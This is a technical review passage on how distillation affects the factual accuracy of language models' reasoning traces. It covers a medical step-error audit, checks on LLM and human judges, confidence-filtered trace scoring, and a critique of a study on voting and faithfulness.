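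For the audit, Jiang and colleagues took one trace per test question from each model, the first of the 64 they had sampled for majority voting. A program cut each trace at its numbered items, or at paragraph breaks if it had no numbered list, and kept at most 12 steps. An LLM judge, Kimi-K2.6, received the question, the options, the correct answer and a single step, and labelled that step correct, wrong or uncertain. It never saw the rest of the trace, so a convincing overall story couldn't sway it. The prompt also told it to ignore tone, fluency and expressions of certainty, and to ask only whether the medical content was false. The step error rate leaves out the uncertain steps:

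$$\text{step error rate}=\frac{n_{\text{wrong}}}{n_{\text{wrong}}+n_{\text{correct}}}.$$

A step counts as wrong if it contains at least one false claim, so a step error rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of the medical claims are false. The judge evaluates each step on its own, so a false idea that the model raises and later corrects still counts as an error.

### The scores before and after distillation

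| MedQA test set | Base student | Distilled student |
|---|---:|---:|
| Greedy accuracy | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| Average accuracy of a single sample | 71.4% | 76.2% |
| SC@64 | 74.7% | 84.1% |
| ECE | 0.096 | 0.034 |
| Brier score | 0.158 | 0.106 |
| Step error rate | 30.6% | 50.3% |

The teacher's traces on the test questions had a step error rate of 17.3%, much lower than either student's. The distilled student therefore learned from a fairly accurate source but still made more errors than before distillation.

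The step error rates in the table pool the steps from all questions, so questions with long traces count for more. If we compute a rate for each question and compare the two models on the same questions, the average increase is 16.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 14.5 to 17.7. That interval accounts for variation between questions but not between training runs, because the team trained each student only once.

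Jiang and colleagues don't say, in the main text or the appendices, which confidence they used for the ECE and the Brier score. They most likely used the vote share among the 64 samples, since they had already collected the votes. If so, part of the better calibration may reflect more disagreement between samples rather than an improvement in the student's ability to state its own confidence. Majority voting beat the average single sample by 3.3 points before distillation and by 7.9 points after it, and voting can only help when samples disagree. More disagreement means lower vote shares, which would bring an overconfident model's confidence closer to its accuracy.

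The distilled student makes more step errors than the base student even when both reach the correct answer. On the 784 questions where both audited traces ended in the correct option, the step error rate rose from 22.1% in the base student to 37.5% in the distilled student, and the average increase per question was 12.1 points. On the 207 questions where both were wrong, the rate rose from 49.4% to 74.8%. Traces with correct answers have fewer errors in both models, so filtering by answer helps somewhat. But if a developer used the distilled student as the next teacher and kept only its traces with correct answers, 40.5% of the steps in that set would be wrong by Kimi's labels, a higher rate than in the base student's unfiltered traces.

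### Wrong steps per question

The rate of wrong steps rose both because wrong steps became more common and because correct ones became rarer. Dividing Jiang and colleagues' published step counts by the 1,273 questions shows both changes.

| Steps per question | Base student | Distilled student |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong | 2.45 | 3.23 |
| Correct | 5.56 | 3.19 |
| Uncertain | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Total | 8.79 | 7.04 |

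The loss of correct steps raised the error rate more than the increase in wrong steps did. The change in wrong steps alone would have raised it from 30.6% to 36.7%, while the change in correct steps alone would have raised it to 43.4%.

Distillation added about 0.8 wrong steps per trace, an increase of a third, and raised the chance that a given step contains an error by nearly two thirds. The step error rate describes the risk to someone who relies on a single step much better than the risk to someone who reads the whole trace.

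Some of the lost correct steps may have been trivial, since a step that restates the patient's symptoms is easy to get right. The base student also uses numbered outlines with headings more often, while the distilled student writes smoother prose. But headings aren't the main reason for the pooled gap, which was still 17.0 points after the team excluded purely structural steps.

The distilled student may pack more claims into each step, which would give every step more chances to contain an error. Comparing steps of similar length left a gap of 17.4 points, so longer steps don't explain the result. But length is only a rough proxy for the number of claims, because one writer can make three medical assertions in the space another uses for one. Answering the question would require an error rate per claim, and the study measures errors only per step.

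### Where the extra correct answers came from

Distillation corrected 159 wrong majority votes and made 40 correct ones wrong. The net gain of 119 questions accounts for the whole 9.4-point rise in SC@64. To see where the gain came from, Jiang and colleagues ranked the answer options on each question by how many of the base student's 64 votes each option received.

| Place of the correct option in the base student's vote | Questions | Majority became right | Majority became wrong | Change in the correct option's vote share |
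|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 951 | – | 40 | −2.2 points |
| Second | 196 | 123 | – | +28.0 points |
| Third | 56 | 21 | – | +20.2 points |
| Fourth | 22 | 8 | – | +27.5 points |
| No votes | 48 | 7 | – | +18.5 points |

On more than three quarters of the rescued questions, the correct option had been the runner-up, meaning the base student already reached the right answer in some samples but not often enough to win the vote. Distillation rescued 63% of all runner-up questions, but only 15% of the questions on which none of the 64 samples had found the right answer. Rescues were also rare on two other medical tests when the correct option had received no votes.

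So the student mostly became better at choosing among answers it could already reach. This helps explain why its answers improved while its steps got worse. The student can shift votes among the four options without learning any new medical facts, and fine-tuning could also have taught it to write sentences that require facts it doesn't have.

Step errors increased in every row of the table, by amounts ranging from 6.0 points where the correct option had come first to 19.5 points where it had come third, so the extra errors don't come only from hard questions that the student has newly learned to answer. These increases are probably based on labels from GLM-4-32B, a more conservative judge than Kimi. Weighted by group size, they average about 8 points, which is close to the 7.7-point gap found with GLM-4-32B. Kimi's labels gave a gap of 16 points on a subset of the same size.

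### Checking the judge

Language-model judges make mistakes, so much of the study tests whether the result is an artefact of using Kimi as the judge. Two smaller judges, GLM-4-32B and Hunyuan-A13B, labelled the steps for 500 questions under the same instruction to ignore tone. The gaps below are in percentage points, with all steps pooled.

| Judge | Base student | Distilled student | Gap | Gap if uncertain steps count as correct | Gap if they count as wrong |
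|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.6% | 50.3% | 19.8 | 18.1 | 18.0 |
| GLM-4-32B | 9.7% | 17.3% | 7.7 | 1.6 | 9.9 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 18.2% | 26.0% | 7.7 | 0.25 | 9.0 |

All three judges found a higher error rate after distillation, but the evidence from the two smaller judges is weak because they gave no verdict for 61% to 76% of the students' steps. If all those steps were correct, Hunyuan's gap would almost disappear.

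Hunyuan also marked fewer wrong steps in the distilled student's traces, 217 compared with 264 for the base student. The error rate based on Hunyuan's labels rose only because the number of steps marked correct fell from 1,183 to 619. GLM's count of wrong steps rose slightly, from 167 to 186. The smaller judges' results thus match Kimi's in showing that a larger share of the decided steps is wrong, but they don't clearly show that a trace contains more errors.

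Counting every uncertain step as correct is an extreme assumption, and Kimi, which reached a verdict far more often, found many errors. But the two smaller judges, GLM and Hunyuan, offer little reassurance to anyone who distrusts Kimi. They agreed only moderately on the student and teacher steps where both reached a verdict (a kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The human check is more persuasive. Two clinical experts independently labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them. With the sample weighted to represent all the steps, the first expert found errors in 22.8% of the base student's steps and 35.8% of the distilled student's, and the second found them in 23.7% and 36.6%. Both gaps are about 13 points, roughly two thirds of Kimi's pooled gap. For the teacher's steps, the first expert's figure was only 4.4% and the second's was 8.3%.

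Kimi seems to have got the direction of the gap right but flagged too many steps, especially for the distilled student, where it flagged half and the experts little more than a third. The experts' percentages are fairly imprecise because the 450 steps were divided among three models. But two people working separately would be unlikely to find the same gap if distillation had made no difference.

### Changing the conditions of the audit

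Jiang and colleagues also varied the audit and the training data, using Kimi as judge and 500 questions each time. The last column gives the average increase per question. For the original student and prompt, that increase was 16.0 points, also on 500 questions.

| Change | Base student | Distilled student | Average increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge doesn't see the correct answer | 28.8% | 46.2% | 14.2 points |
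| Writing styles swapped | 26.1% | 47.7% | 18.6 points |
| Traces cut into groups of sentences | 60.1% | 77.5% | 13.4 points |
| Traces cut into equal numbers of words | 59.1% | 77.3% | 15.2 points |
| No answer-hinted traces in training | 31.0% | 46.1% | 11.8 points |

Hiding the correct answer matters because a judge who knows the diagnosis may be unfair to a step that considers a different one. The overall gap remained when the answer was hidden, but the evidence weakened for steps that propose or weigh diagnoses. With the answer visible, the error rate for these steps rose from 31.1% to 61.8% after distillation, the largest increase for any kind of step. With the answer hidden, it rose from 33.2% to 43.3%, and the average increase per question was no longer statistically significant. There is good evidence that distillation increased errors overall, but not that it harmed diagnostic reasoning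 in particular.

In the style swap, Kimi rewrote the base student's steps as fluent prose and the distilled student's as a numbered outline. The gap didn't shrink, which counts strongly against the idea that it exists only because the judge scores the distilled student's style lower. The control isn't fully independent, since Kimi also checked that the rewriting preserved the content and then judged the result.

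Cutting the traces differently changed the error rates a lot but the gap only slightly. The base student's error rate nearly doubled because the new segments often contained several claims, and one false claim is enough to mark the whole segment wrong. Step error rates from two studies that cut traces differently are therefore not comparable, even if they use the same judge.

The last row in the table shows the result of training without the traces that the teacher wrote with the answer in view. The average increase was 4.2 points smaller, so about a quarter of the effect seems to come from these traces, which make up 4.3% of the training data. However, this comparison required a new training run, and the confidence interval for the difference (2.0 to 6.4 points) again doesn't account for variation between training runs. Even if the estimate is right, most of the increase remains without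 these traces.

The team also trained a Qwen3-8B student on traces from Qwen3-14B, a weaker teacher that needed the hint for 11.0% of its traces. Kimi found a step error rate of 41.1% for this student, about halfway between the base student and the original distilled student. Its SC@64 rose less than the original distilled student's, to 78.8%. The lower error rate suggests that hints are not the only factor, since they alone should have made this student worse than the original distilled one.

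Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a smaller teaching signal with a smaller downside. Alternatively, a teacher from the student's own model family may make claims that the student can better support. The ordering is not very certain, because Hunyuan gave the two distilled students almost the same error rate, 26.4% with the weaker teacher and 26.0% with the stronger one.

### Hedging words

Hedging words such as "may" and "likely" carry some information about whether a step is wrong. A hedged step was 24.6 points more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one in the base student's traces, and 23.1 points more likely in the distilled student's.

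But overall hedging barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.42 on the study's measure, while the error rate rose by 20 points. Hedging can help a reader decide which steps in a trace to check first. However, a reader who had learned from the base student how far to trust an unhedged step would trust the distilled student's unhedged steps too much.

To test whether distillation had damaged the student's ability to express caution, the team looked for the source of hedging in the base model's hidden states. Removing a single direction from the hidden states in the late layers cut the probability of a hedging word from 0.504 to 0.0017 at places where the model had been likely to use one, so hedging depends on that direction. Damage to this mechanism doesn't seem to cause the errors. When the team kept the relevant layers fixed in smaller training runs, Kimi's step error rate was 43.8%, compared with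 44.3% when nothing was fixed.

The models' hidden states may predict errors better than their written text does. A probe trained on the hidden states predicted which steps Kimi would label wrong with an AUROC of 0.83 for the base student and 0.82 for the distilled one. Part of this performance comes from cues such as a step's position, since later steps are wrong more often. The same kind of probe still reached about 0.60 when the team shuffled the labels within each question.

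### Answers fixed in advance

Another possible explanation is that the distilled student picks an option first and then writes reasoning to make it look justified. To test this, Jiang and colleagues cut off each trace after every step, added "The answer is (" and read the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D. They tracked the probability of the option the model eventually chose, whether or not it was correct.

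| Probability and timing of the eventual answer | Base student | Distilled student |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability before any reasoning | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Lowest probability during the trace | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Average step at which the answer settles | 1.35 | 1.69 |

The answer counts as settled once its probability is at least 0.5 higher than the next option's and it stays ahead. The first two numbers fell and the last one rose, the opposite of what should have happened if distillation had taught the student to decide first and justify later.

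So the extra errors probably don't come from an increase in this kind of rationalisation. Jiang and colleagues also conclude that the trace isn't merely an explanation added after the decision, but the test doesn't establish this. In both models the answer has usually settled by the second step, before most of the trace.

Work on other medical models also suggests that answers often don't depend on the details of the trace. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, deleted, reordered or altered parts of models' traces and let the models continue from the damaged text. An 8B student distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 60% accuracy, and HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model of the same size, went from 55% to 56%. The experiment shows that a false step can have little effect on the final answer. It doesn't prove that the models ignore their traces in normal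 use, because they still had the question and may have solved it afresh.

### Other students and medical tests

The team repeated the audit with students of other sizes and families, using one trace per question on 500 MedQA questions.

| Student | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Step error before | Step error after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6% | 76.6% | 31.0% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% | 80.8% | 31.5% | 37.9% |
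| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% | 84.2% | 22.8% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% | 73.6% | 31.2% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6% | 67.6% | 56.5% | 49.1% |

Step errors increased in four of the five students. The increase was much smaller in the two larger Qwen models, averaging 3.9 and 5.2 points per question. This may be because larger models know more of the facts they need to write like the teacher.

After training on MedQA, the Qwen3-8B student also had a higher error rate on two other medical tests. On MedMCQA, its step error rate rose from 32.2% to 49.5% while its accuracy stayed at about 59.5%. On MedBullets5, a set of clinical cases, its accuracy rose from 53.4% to 57.4%, but the share of segments with an error also rose, from 65.5% to 78.4%. The number of wrong segments per case hardly changed, from 3.7 to 3.8, while the number of correct segments fell from 2.0 to 1.1.

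Jiang and colleagues suggest that the student learned to write like an expert without learning enough of what an expert knows. They expect trouble where a short answer gives little evidence of whether the explanation is true and where the student can imitate the teacher's style but lacks some of the knowledge behind it.

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) gives an example outside medicine of a model learning the form of reasoning without the knowledge it needs. The student, Qwen3-4B, had to retrieve a series of facts and pass each result to the next step. After distillation with the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, it followed the step format perfectly but got most of the facts wrong.

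The parallel with the distilled medical model is only partial. When the same experiment used the forward divergence, which penalises a student for giving little probability to what the teacher would write, the student did retrieve the right facts. Fine-tuning on a teacher's traces is closer to this forward version. The medical model might still lack knowledge because its training traces may not have covered the facts the test questions require, but neither study tests that explanation directly.

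### How firm is the medical boundary?

Jiang and colleagues limit their main claim to medicine, partly because of their results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They trained a separate Qwen3-8B student on the teacher's maths traces and asked Kimi to look for errors in arithmetic and logic. Accuracy went from 92.4% to 92.6%, and the step error rate rose from 6.7% to 11.3%.

They treat this as a boundary case because the teacher's rate, 8.8%, was higher than the base student's, so the distilled student could simply be copying the teacher's errors. The teacher also did worse than the base student on a sample from MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

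This is a reason to suspect a different cause in maths, but it doesn't show that the problem is confined to medicine. The step error rate rose by a factor of 1.7 on GSM8K, about the same as the factor of 1.6 on MedQA. The lack of any real gain in accuracy doesn't set GSM8K apart either, because the student's accuracy didn't improve on MedMCQA, and Jiang and colleagues count that result as a replication.

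The step counts are better evidence for a difference between the two subjects. On GSM8K, wrong steps per question rose from 0.59 to 0.62, a 5% increase, compared with 32% on MedQA. Correct steps fell from 8.2 to 4.9, so the maths student mostly wrote shorter solutions with about as many errors as before. Kimi could not classify 13.5% of the distilled student's steps, compared with 0.7% of the base student's, so the pooled gap could be anywhere from 3.1 to 15.9 points depending on how the unclassified steps are counted.

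ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, is a clearer exception. A student distilled for that test improved its accuracy from 92.6% to 94.6%, while its pooled step error rate fell from 9.2% to 8.6% and its wrong steps per question fell from 0.56 to 0.40. The error rate rises slightly, by 1.1 points, when averaged by question, because one error weighs more in a shorter trace. The base student already knew most of the answers, and the explanations were short and closely tied to the answers. It's unclear which of these protected the student.

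The medical subject matter can't fully explain the results, because Mistral-7B's step error rate fell after distillation on the same questions. Mistral-7B started with much lower accuracy and a much higher step error rate than the other students, and had more to gain from any competent teacher. The improvement in its steps is uncertain, though, because Kimi couldn't classify 14.9% of Mistral-7B's steps as right or wrong after distillation, compared with 0.1% before. If all of those steps were wrong, the error rate would have stayed at about 57%.

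*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) also supports the idea that a weak starting model can gain factual accuracy from training on traces. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model without instruction tuning, on medical traces. GPT-4o then checked each step against passages it had retrieved from medical textbooks. The average share of steps consistent with the textbooks rose from 49.7% to 63.4%, whereas Qwen3-8B's fell. However, each step did less on average to make the correct answer predictable, so training on traces can evidently make a student's statements more accurate but its reasoning less efficient.

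The boundary seems to depend on the student's starting knowledge and on how much the answer reveals about the explanation, and medicine seems to be one bad case among others. A proper test would vary the student's knowledge while keeping the subject fixed. The Mistral result is a start, but Mistral differs from Qwen in many ways besides its starting knowledge.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to students that imitate long reasoning traces, such as the R1-Distill models. A longer trace gives the teacher more chances to notice and correct its mistakes, and its student may learn to do the same. But it also contains more ideas that the model tries and rejects, and a judge that sees one step at a time would count many of these as errors. An audit of such a student would have to separate the false claims the student later corrects from those it doesn't.

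## Scoring the traces that voting and confidence select

The medical audit judged the first trace that each model produced. Many systems instead sample several traces and take a vote, or drop the traces in which the model's confidence is low, a method that Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Deep Think with Confidence*. Any reasoning that users of these systems see comes from the remaining traces, which could be better or worse than average.

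Pathak and colleagues designed the Filtered Reasoning Score (FRS), which grades only the traces in which a model was most confident.

### How the score works

The model first answers every question in a benchmark 16 times, with some randomness. Each trace then gets a confidence based on the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. Since most tokens in any trace are easy to predict, the calculation uses only the least probable tenth. If $B(r)$ is that tenth of the tokens in trace $r$, and $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$, the confidence is

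$$C(r)=\frac{1}{|B(r)|}\sum_{j\in B(r)}p_j.$$

Many of these tokens are interchangeable openers such as "Okay" and "Alright". Others express doubt, such as "confuse" and "messed". Pathak and colleagues tried cutoffs from 5% to 40% and chose 10% because it best separated right answers from wrong ones.

All the traces for a benchmark then go into one pool, and the most confident 10% form the selected set $T$. A question can supply several of these traces or none, and on average about 64% of questions supply at least one. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, marks selected traces from 1 to 5 on faithfulness (in the sense of internal consistency), utility, coherence and factuality. If $R(r)$ is the average of the four marks, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, then

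$$\text{FRS}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{r\in T}R(r).$$

To save money, the team had the judge read only a sample of 50 traces from the selected set. Judging nine models on six benchmarks cost about $12, including the comparison traces from less confident bands.

Three of the four marks in FRS, faithfulness, utility and coherence, measure nearly the same thing, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 between them. Factuality is much more independent but makes up only a quarter of the score, so FRS mostly measures how orderly an argument is. The step error rate in the medical audit measured whether the statements were true, so a model could easily do well on one measure and badly on the other.

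One printed trace shows how this affects models that check their own work. The 1.5B student distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had to add 11 to the greatest common factor of 6,432 and 132. It first found a factor of 4, then 12, wrote that it was confused, rechecked the result by other methods and gave the correct answer, 23. The judge gave it 2 out of 5 on every quality. That seems harsh for a trace in which the model corrected its own mistake, though a reader would have had to read four calculations.

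Expressions of doubt probably lower both the confidence and the quality score of a trace like this, so some of the agreement between confidence and quality may come from how the score is built.

### Distilled models under the filter

The nine models include the 1.5B and 7B R1-Distill students and Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14B student from Microsoft. The table gives averages over four maths benchmarks, one science benchmark (GPQA) and one commonsense benchmark (CommonsenseQA). The sampled and top-10% columns come from the runs with 16 traces per question.

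| Model | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Accuracy of top 10% | Judge's score, random traces | FRS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5 | 66.0 | 64.5 | 73.2 | 68.1 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 68.9 | 74.9 | 79.3 | 77.4 | 69.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 68.2 | 72.3 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.8 | 56.2 | 68.0 | 71.9 | 76.3 |
| Phi-4 | 62.5 | 50.4 | 51.2 | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.3 | 52.4 | 64.6 | 62.8 | 63.1 |
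| Qwen2.5-Math | 56.4 | 58.1 | 49.8 | 74.4 | 73.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.9 | 54.4 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 79.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 24.8 | 27.9 | 15.1 | 41.7 | 26.3 |

Pathak and colleagues highlight the 1.5B student, which ranks eighth by greedy accuracy and second by FRS, but the two rankings use different traces. The same student ranks sixth by sampled accuracy and third by accuracy on its most confident traces. FRS is based on those same confident traces, so judging the reasoning in them moves the student up by one place.

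Across the nine models, FRS has a rank correlation of 0.15 with greedy accuracy but 0.53 with accuracy on the most confident 10% of traces. Much of the apparent conflict between accuracy and reasoning quality therefore comes from comparing greedy traces with confident ones.

The contrast between Phi-4-Reasoning and the 7B R1-Distill student is harder to explain away. They are within three points in every column except the last, where they differ by almost 19. Pathak and colleagues also report the score for looser filters, so we can work out the average for each confidence band if we assume that the bands count equally.

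| Confidence band | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Phi-4-Reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Top 10% | 88.5 | 69.7 |
| 10–20% | 87.9 | 82.7 |
| 20–30% | 86.1 | 86.7 |
| 30–40% | 84.3 | 85.3 |
| 40–50% | 81.7 | 83.1 |

Phi-4-Reasoning is slightly ahead from the third band on. Its weakness is concentrated in the traces a confidence filter would keep. Phi-4-Reasoning is also uneven across subjects, scoring 33.4 on one of the six benchmarks and averaging 77.0 on the other five.

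Phi-4 is the base model for Phi-4-Reasoning, so comparing them shows what changed with distillation. Sampled accuracy rose by 24.5 points and the judge's score for random traces rose by 2.4, but FRS fell by 4.5. Distillation thus gave better answers and slightly better reasoning on average, but worse reasoning where the model was most confident. The table has no exact base model for the R1-Distill students. The closest is Qwen2.5-Math, from the family that DeepSeek started from, but here the 7B student scores 14.7 points higher on FRS.

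A more practical test compares two traces for the same question. For 50 questions per benchmark, the judge scored the model's most confident trace and another chosen at random. The most confident traces scored 7.6 points higher than the random ones for the 1.5B student and 5.0 points higher for the 7B student. For Phi-4-Reasoning, they scored 13.4 points lower, the worst result of the nine.

The 1.5B student's gain is less than half of the 16.8-point gap between its FRS and its score on random traces. Much of the rest probably comes from pooling all the questions, because a pooled filter can also favour questions on which the student reasons well. Pathak and colleagues show that the selected traces don't come mainly from easy questions, but their figures are averages over all models.

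FRS predicted these gains and losses moderately well ($r=0.49$), while accuracy didn't predict them. The correlation fell to 0.37 when a different judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the pairs of traces. Some correlation is expected because both quantities depend on the quality of a model's most confident traces, but the result still supports using FRS as a check before deploying a confidence filter. The check should use questions like those the system will face, since on GPQA both R1-Distill students were more confident on average in wrong traces than in right ones, the reverse of the pattern on the maths benchmarks.

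### Repetition that raises confidence

Pathak and colleagues attribute the low score of Phi-4-Reasoning to loops. In one example, the model has to work out how many pages Frank reads per day if he finishes a 249-page book in three days. It divides 249 by 3, gets 83, and then writes variations on "I'll produce final answer" for about 8,600 characters. The trace is at the 96th percentile of confidence. The judge gave it 5 for factuality, 2 for faithfulness, and 1 each for utility and coherence.

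The formula for confidence explains how this happens. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens, ten with a probability of 0.4 and ninety with 0.95. The least probable tenth is the ten uncertain tokens, so the confidence is 0.4. Now add a loop of 1,900 tokens, each with a probability of 0.999 because the model has just written the same thing. The least probable tenth now has 200 tokens, so it takes in the whole solution and 100 tokens of the loop:

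$$C=\frac{10(0.4)+90(0.95)+100(0.999)}{200}\approx 0.95.$$

The model is no more certain about the arithmetic, but its measured confidence has more than doubled. Using a fixed number of uncertain tokens instead of a fixed share would make the measure much less sensitive to this kind of padding.

In the book example, the reasoning is fine but the model fails to stop. A program could detect the loop and cut it off, and the trace would then presumably score well. Another looping trace has a more serious fault. The model names the correct option for a physics question without deriving it, then repeats its choice for about 6,000 characters. The score doesn't distinguish these two cases very well, even though only the first trace would be useful to a reader.

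When confidence is measured by vote share, which ignores token probabilities, Phi-4-Reasoning moves from sixth to fourth, the 7B R1-Distill student stays first, and the 1.5B student drops to third. These rankings are based on only 10 to 46 judged traces for each model and benchmark, but they suggest that the confidence formula partly explains Phi-4-Reasoning's low rank.

### Does reinforcement learning explain the difference?

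According to Pathak and colleagues, all the models whose scores improve under tighter filtering had RL after pretraining, and those whose scores get worse did not. They call the pattern suggestive and add that their experiments weren't designed to isolate the effect of RL.

The training records contradict it. The 1.5B R1-Distill student improves more than any other model, gaining 7.7 points when the filter keeps a tenth of the traces instead of half. The 7B student gains 2.8 points. *DeepSeek-R1* states that neither student had an RL stage.

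Phi-4-Reasoning had the same general kind of training. In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning Phi-4 on answers to more than 1.4 million prompts, with reasoning traces written by OpenAI's o3-mini. They used RL only for a separate variant, Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The sharpest contrast in the study is therefore between student models that were all fine-tuned on traces.

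Benefits inherited from a teacher's RL wouldn't distinguish the R1-Distill students from Phi-4-Reasoning either, because RL was presumably also important in training Phi-4-Reasoning's teacher, o3-mini. RL might still help confidence track quality. Scoring Phi-4-reasoning-plus would test this, because it differs from Phi-4-Reasoning only by a short RL phase on about 6,000 maths problems.

It may be more useful to look at looping. *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's report on small models, describes a 3B model that became verbose and repetitive, and sometimes never stopped writing, after plain fine-tuning on a mixture of short answers and long traces. Training it to match a teacher's token probabilities reduced the problem. Fine-tuning on traces can evidently cause loops, but this doesn't explain why the much larger Phi-4-Reasoning had them in its most confident traces and the R1-Distill students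 apparently did not.

The prompt could have contributed. Abdin and colleagues trained their model to write a block of thinking followed by a block with the answer. Pathak and colleagues gave every model two short worked examples and asked for a boxed answer or an option letter. A model that repeatedly states its final answer may be failing to move from the first block to the second. This is only a guess, but it would be easy to check by repeating the test with the model's own format.

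### Prompts, token limits and the answer key

The accuracy figures also suggest that the test setup didn't suit the distilled models. All percentages below are for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Student | DeepSeek's report, sampled | Pathak and colleagues, sampled | Pathak and colleagues, greedy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.9 | 55.2 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.8 | 72.0 | 63.6 |

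Greedy decoding explains some of the gap, since it makes these models repeat themselves more. But even the sampled figures are 20 to 29 points below DeepSeek's. The worked examples in the prompts may also have lowered the scores, because this kind of few-shot prompting consistently made R1 itself worse in DeepSeek's tests. The models distilled from R1 may have the same weakness, especially if short examples led them to write short solutions.

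A limit on output length might also help explain why the students' confident traces look so much better than the rest. DeepSeek allowed 32,768 tokens per response, while Pathak and colleagues state no limit. Loops rarely end by themselves, yet the printed ones stop after 6,000 to 8,600 characters, or very roughly 2,000 tokens, so there may have been a limit of about that length. Such a limit would have cut off many R1-Distill traces before they reached an answer, and the traces that did finish would tend to be short and direct.

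Some of the greedy results look more like failures to record an answer than failures to reason. The 1.5B student's greedy accuracy on AQuA was 11.0%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, while its sampled accuracy was 42.1%. Its eighth-place ranking depends on results like these, so it is weak evidence of the student's ability.

This partly favours judging the reasoning, because a judge can give credit for a sensible argument even if a program fails to find the answer in it. When Pathak and colleagues compared four ways of prompting and decoding, rankings by the judge's score (without the confidence filter) were more stable than rankings by accuracy. The average rank correlation was 0.72 for the judge's score and 0.49 for accuracy.

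The judge isn't independent of accuracy, however, because its prompt includes the correct answer. It can mark down a trace for missing that answer, or score a bad argument too high for reaching it. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* gives some reason to worry about the second error, since leading reasoning models scored as low as 48% there when they evaluated maths solutions with valid answers but trivial flaws in the reasoning.

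The answer key doesn't determine the marks. Phi-4-Reasoning has the most accurate confident traces but ranks sixth, while Phi-4 has an FRS of 74.2 although only about half of its confident traces are right. Ten people also marked 500 traces without seeing the judge's scores, and 78% of the judge's marks were within one point of theirs. But like the judge, they saw the correct answers, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias. Hiding the answers, as in the medical audit, would be a better check.

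### Does voting improve the reasoning?

A majority vote can select a better answer without changing the traces. Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise. With five independent samples, the majority is right about 68% of the time. Each trace still has a 60% chance of reaching the right answer, and if a third of the traces that reach it contain a false statement, the vote doesn't change that fraction.

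Abdin and colleagues found that, with enough parallel samples on AIME 2025, their models passed the baseline accuracy of o3-mini, the teacher whose traces they were trained on. The extra samples made the combined answer more reliable, but the models still produced the same kind of traces.

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tried to measure directly how voting affects faithfulness. The study used 100 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K and four large models, none of them a small distilled student. Each model produced 1, 5 or 20 traces per problem and, separately, an answer with no explanation. Mehta counted a trace as faithful if its answer differed from the unexplained one, on the theory that the reasoning must have changed the answer. The score is the share of traces counted as faithful.

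| Model | Accuracy with 1 / 5 / 20 traces | Faithfulness with 1 / 5 / 20 traces |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0% / 90.0% / 86.0% | 0.540 / 0.510 / 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.0% / 74.3% / 74.3% | 0.270 / 0.891 / 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98.0% / 99.0% / 98.0% | 0.440 / 0.476 / 0.541 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 81.0% / 86.0% / 83.0% | 0.260 / 0.212 / 0.217 |

Mehta concludes that the effect depends on the model, and suggests that Claude "overthinks" when it has to produce several traces. But the model doesn't know how many traces the experimenter will collect. If $f_j$ is 1 when trace $j$ counts as faithful and 0 otherwise, and every trace comes from the same model and prompt, then

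$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j\right]=\mathbb{E}[f_1]$$

for any $N$. More samples make the estimate more precise and leave its expected value alone. A rise from 0.270 to 0.891 followed by a fall to 0.661 is far too large to be chance, so something else must have changed between the runs. Failed requests or misread answers are possible causes, because a direct answer that the program misreads would usually count as different and make the trace look faithful.

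Other numbers in the study also look wrong. No whole number of correct answers out of 100 gives 74.3%, and Mehta's own count of problems gained and lost implies 74. With one yes-or-no result per problem, the 95% interval around GPT-5.2's first faithfulness score should run from about 0.44 to 0.64, but Mehta reports 0.50 to 0.58. Claude Opus 4.5's score of 78% is also oddly low, since the much smaller Qwen3-8B got 92.4% on the same test before distillation in the medical study's maths experiment. Mehta's limit of 1,024 tokens per trace or the rules for extracting answers may explain the low score.

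The measure would be doubtful even with clean data. It gives a 0 to a model that explains a sum correctly if the model could also answer it without written reasoning, and a 1 to a model whose reasoning changes a correct direct answer to a wrong one. The accuracy results are also weak. Of the eight comparisons against a single trace, only GPT-5.2's gain with five traces was statistically significant ($p=0.031$). Its gain with 20 traces was smaller and not significant.

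Voting can affect the quality of the reasoning a user sees if the system displays a trace that reached the winning answer. That trace is more likely to have a correct answer, which helps somewhat. But in the medical audit, even the distilled student's traces with correct answers had a higher step error rate than the base student's unselected traces.

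## How reliable the step checkers are

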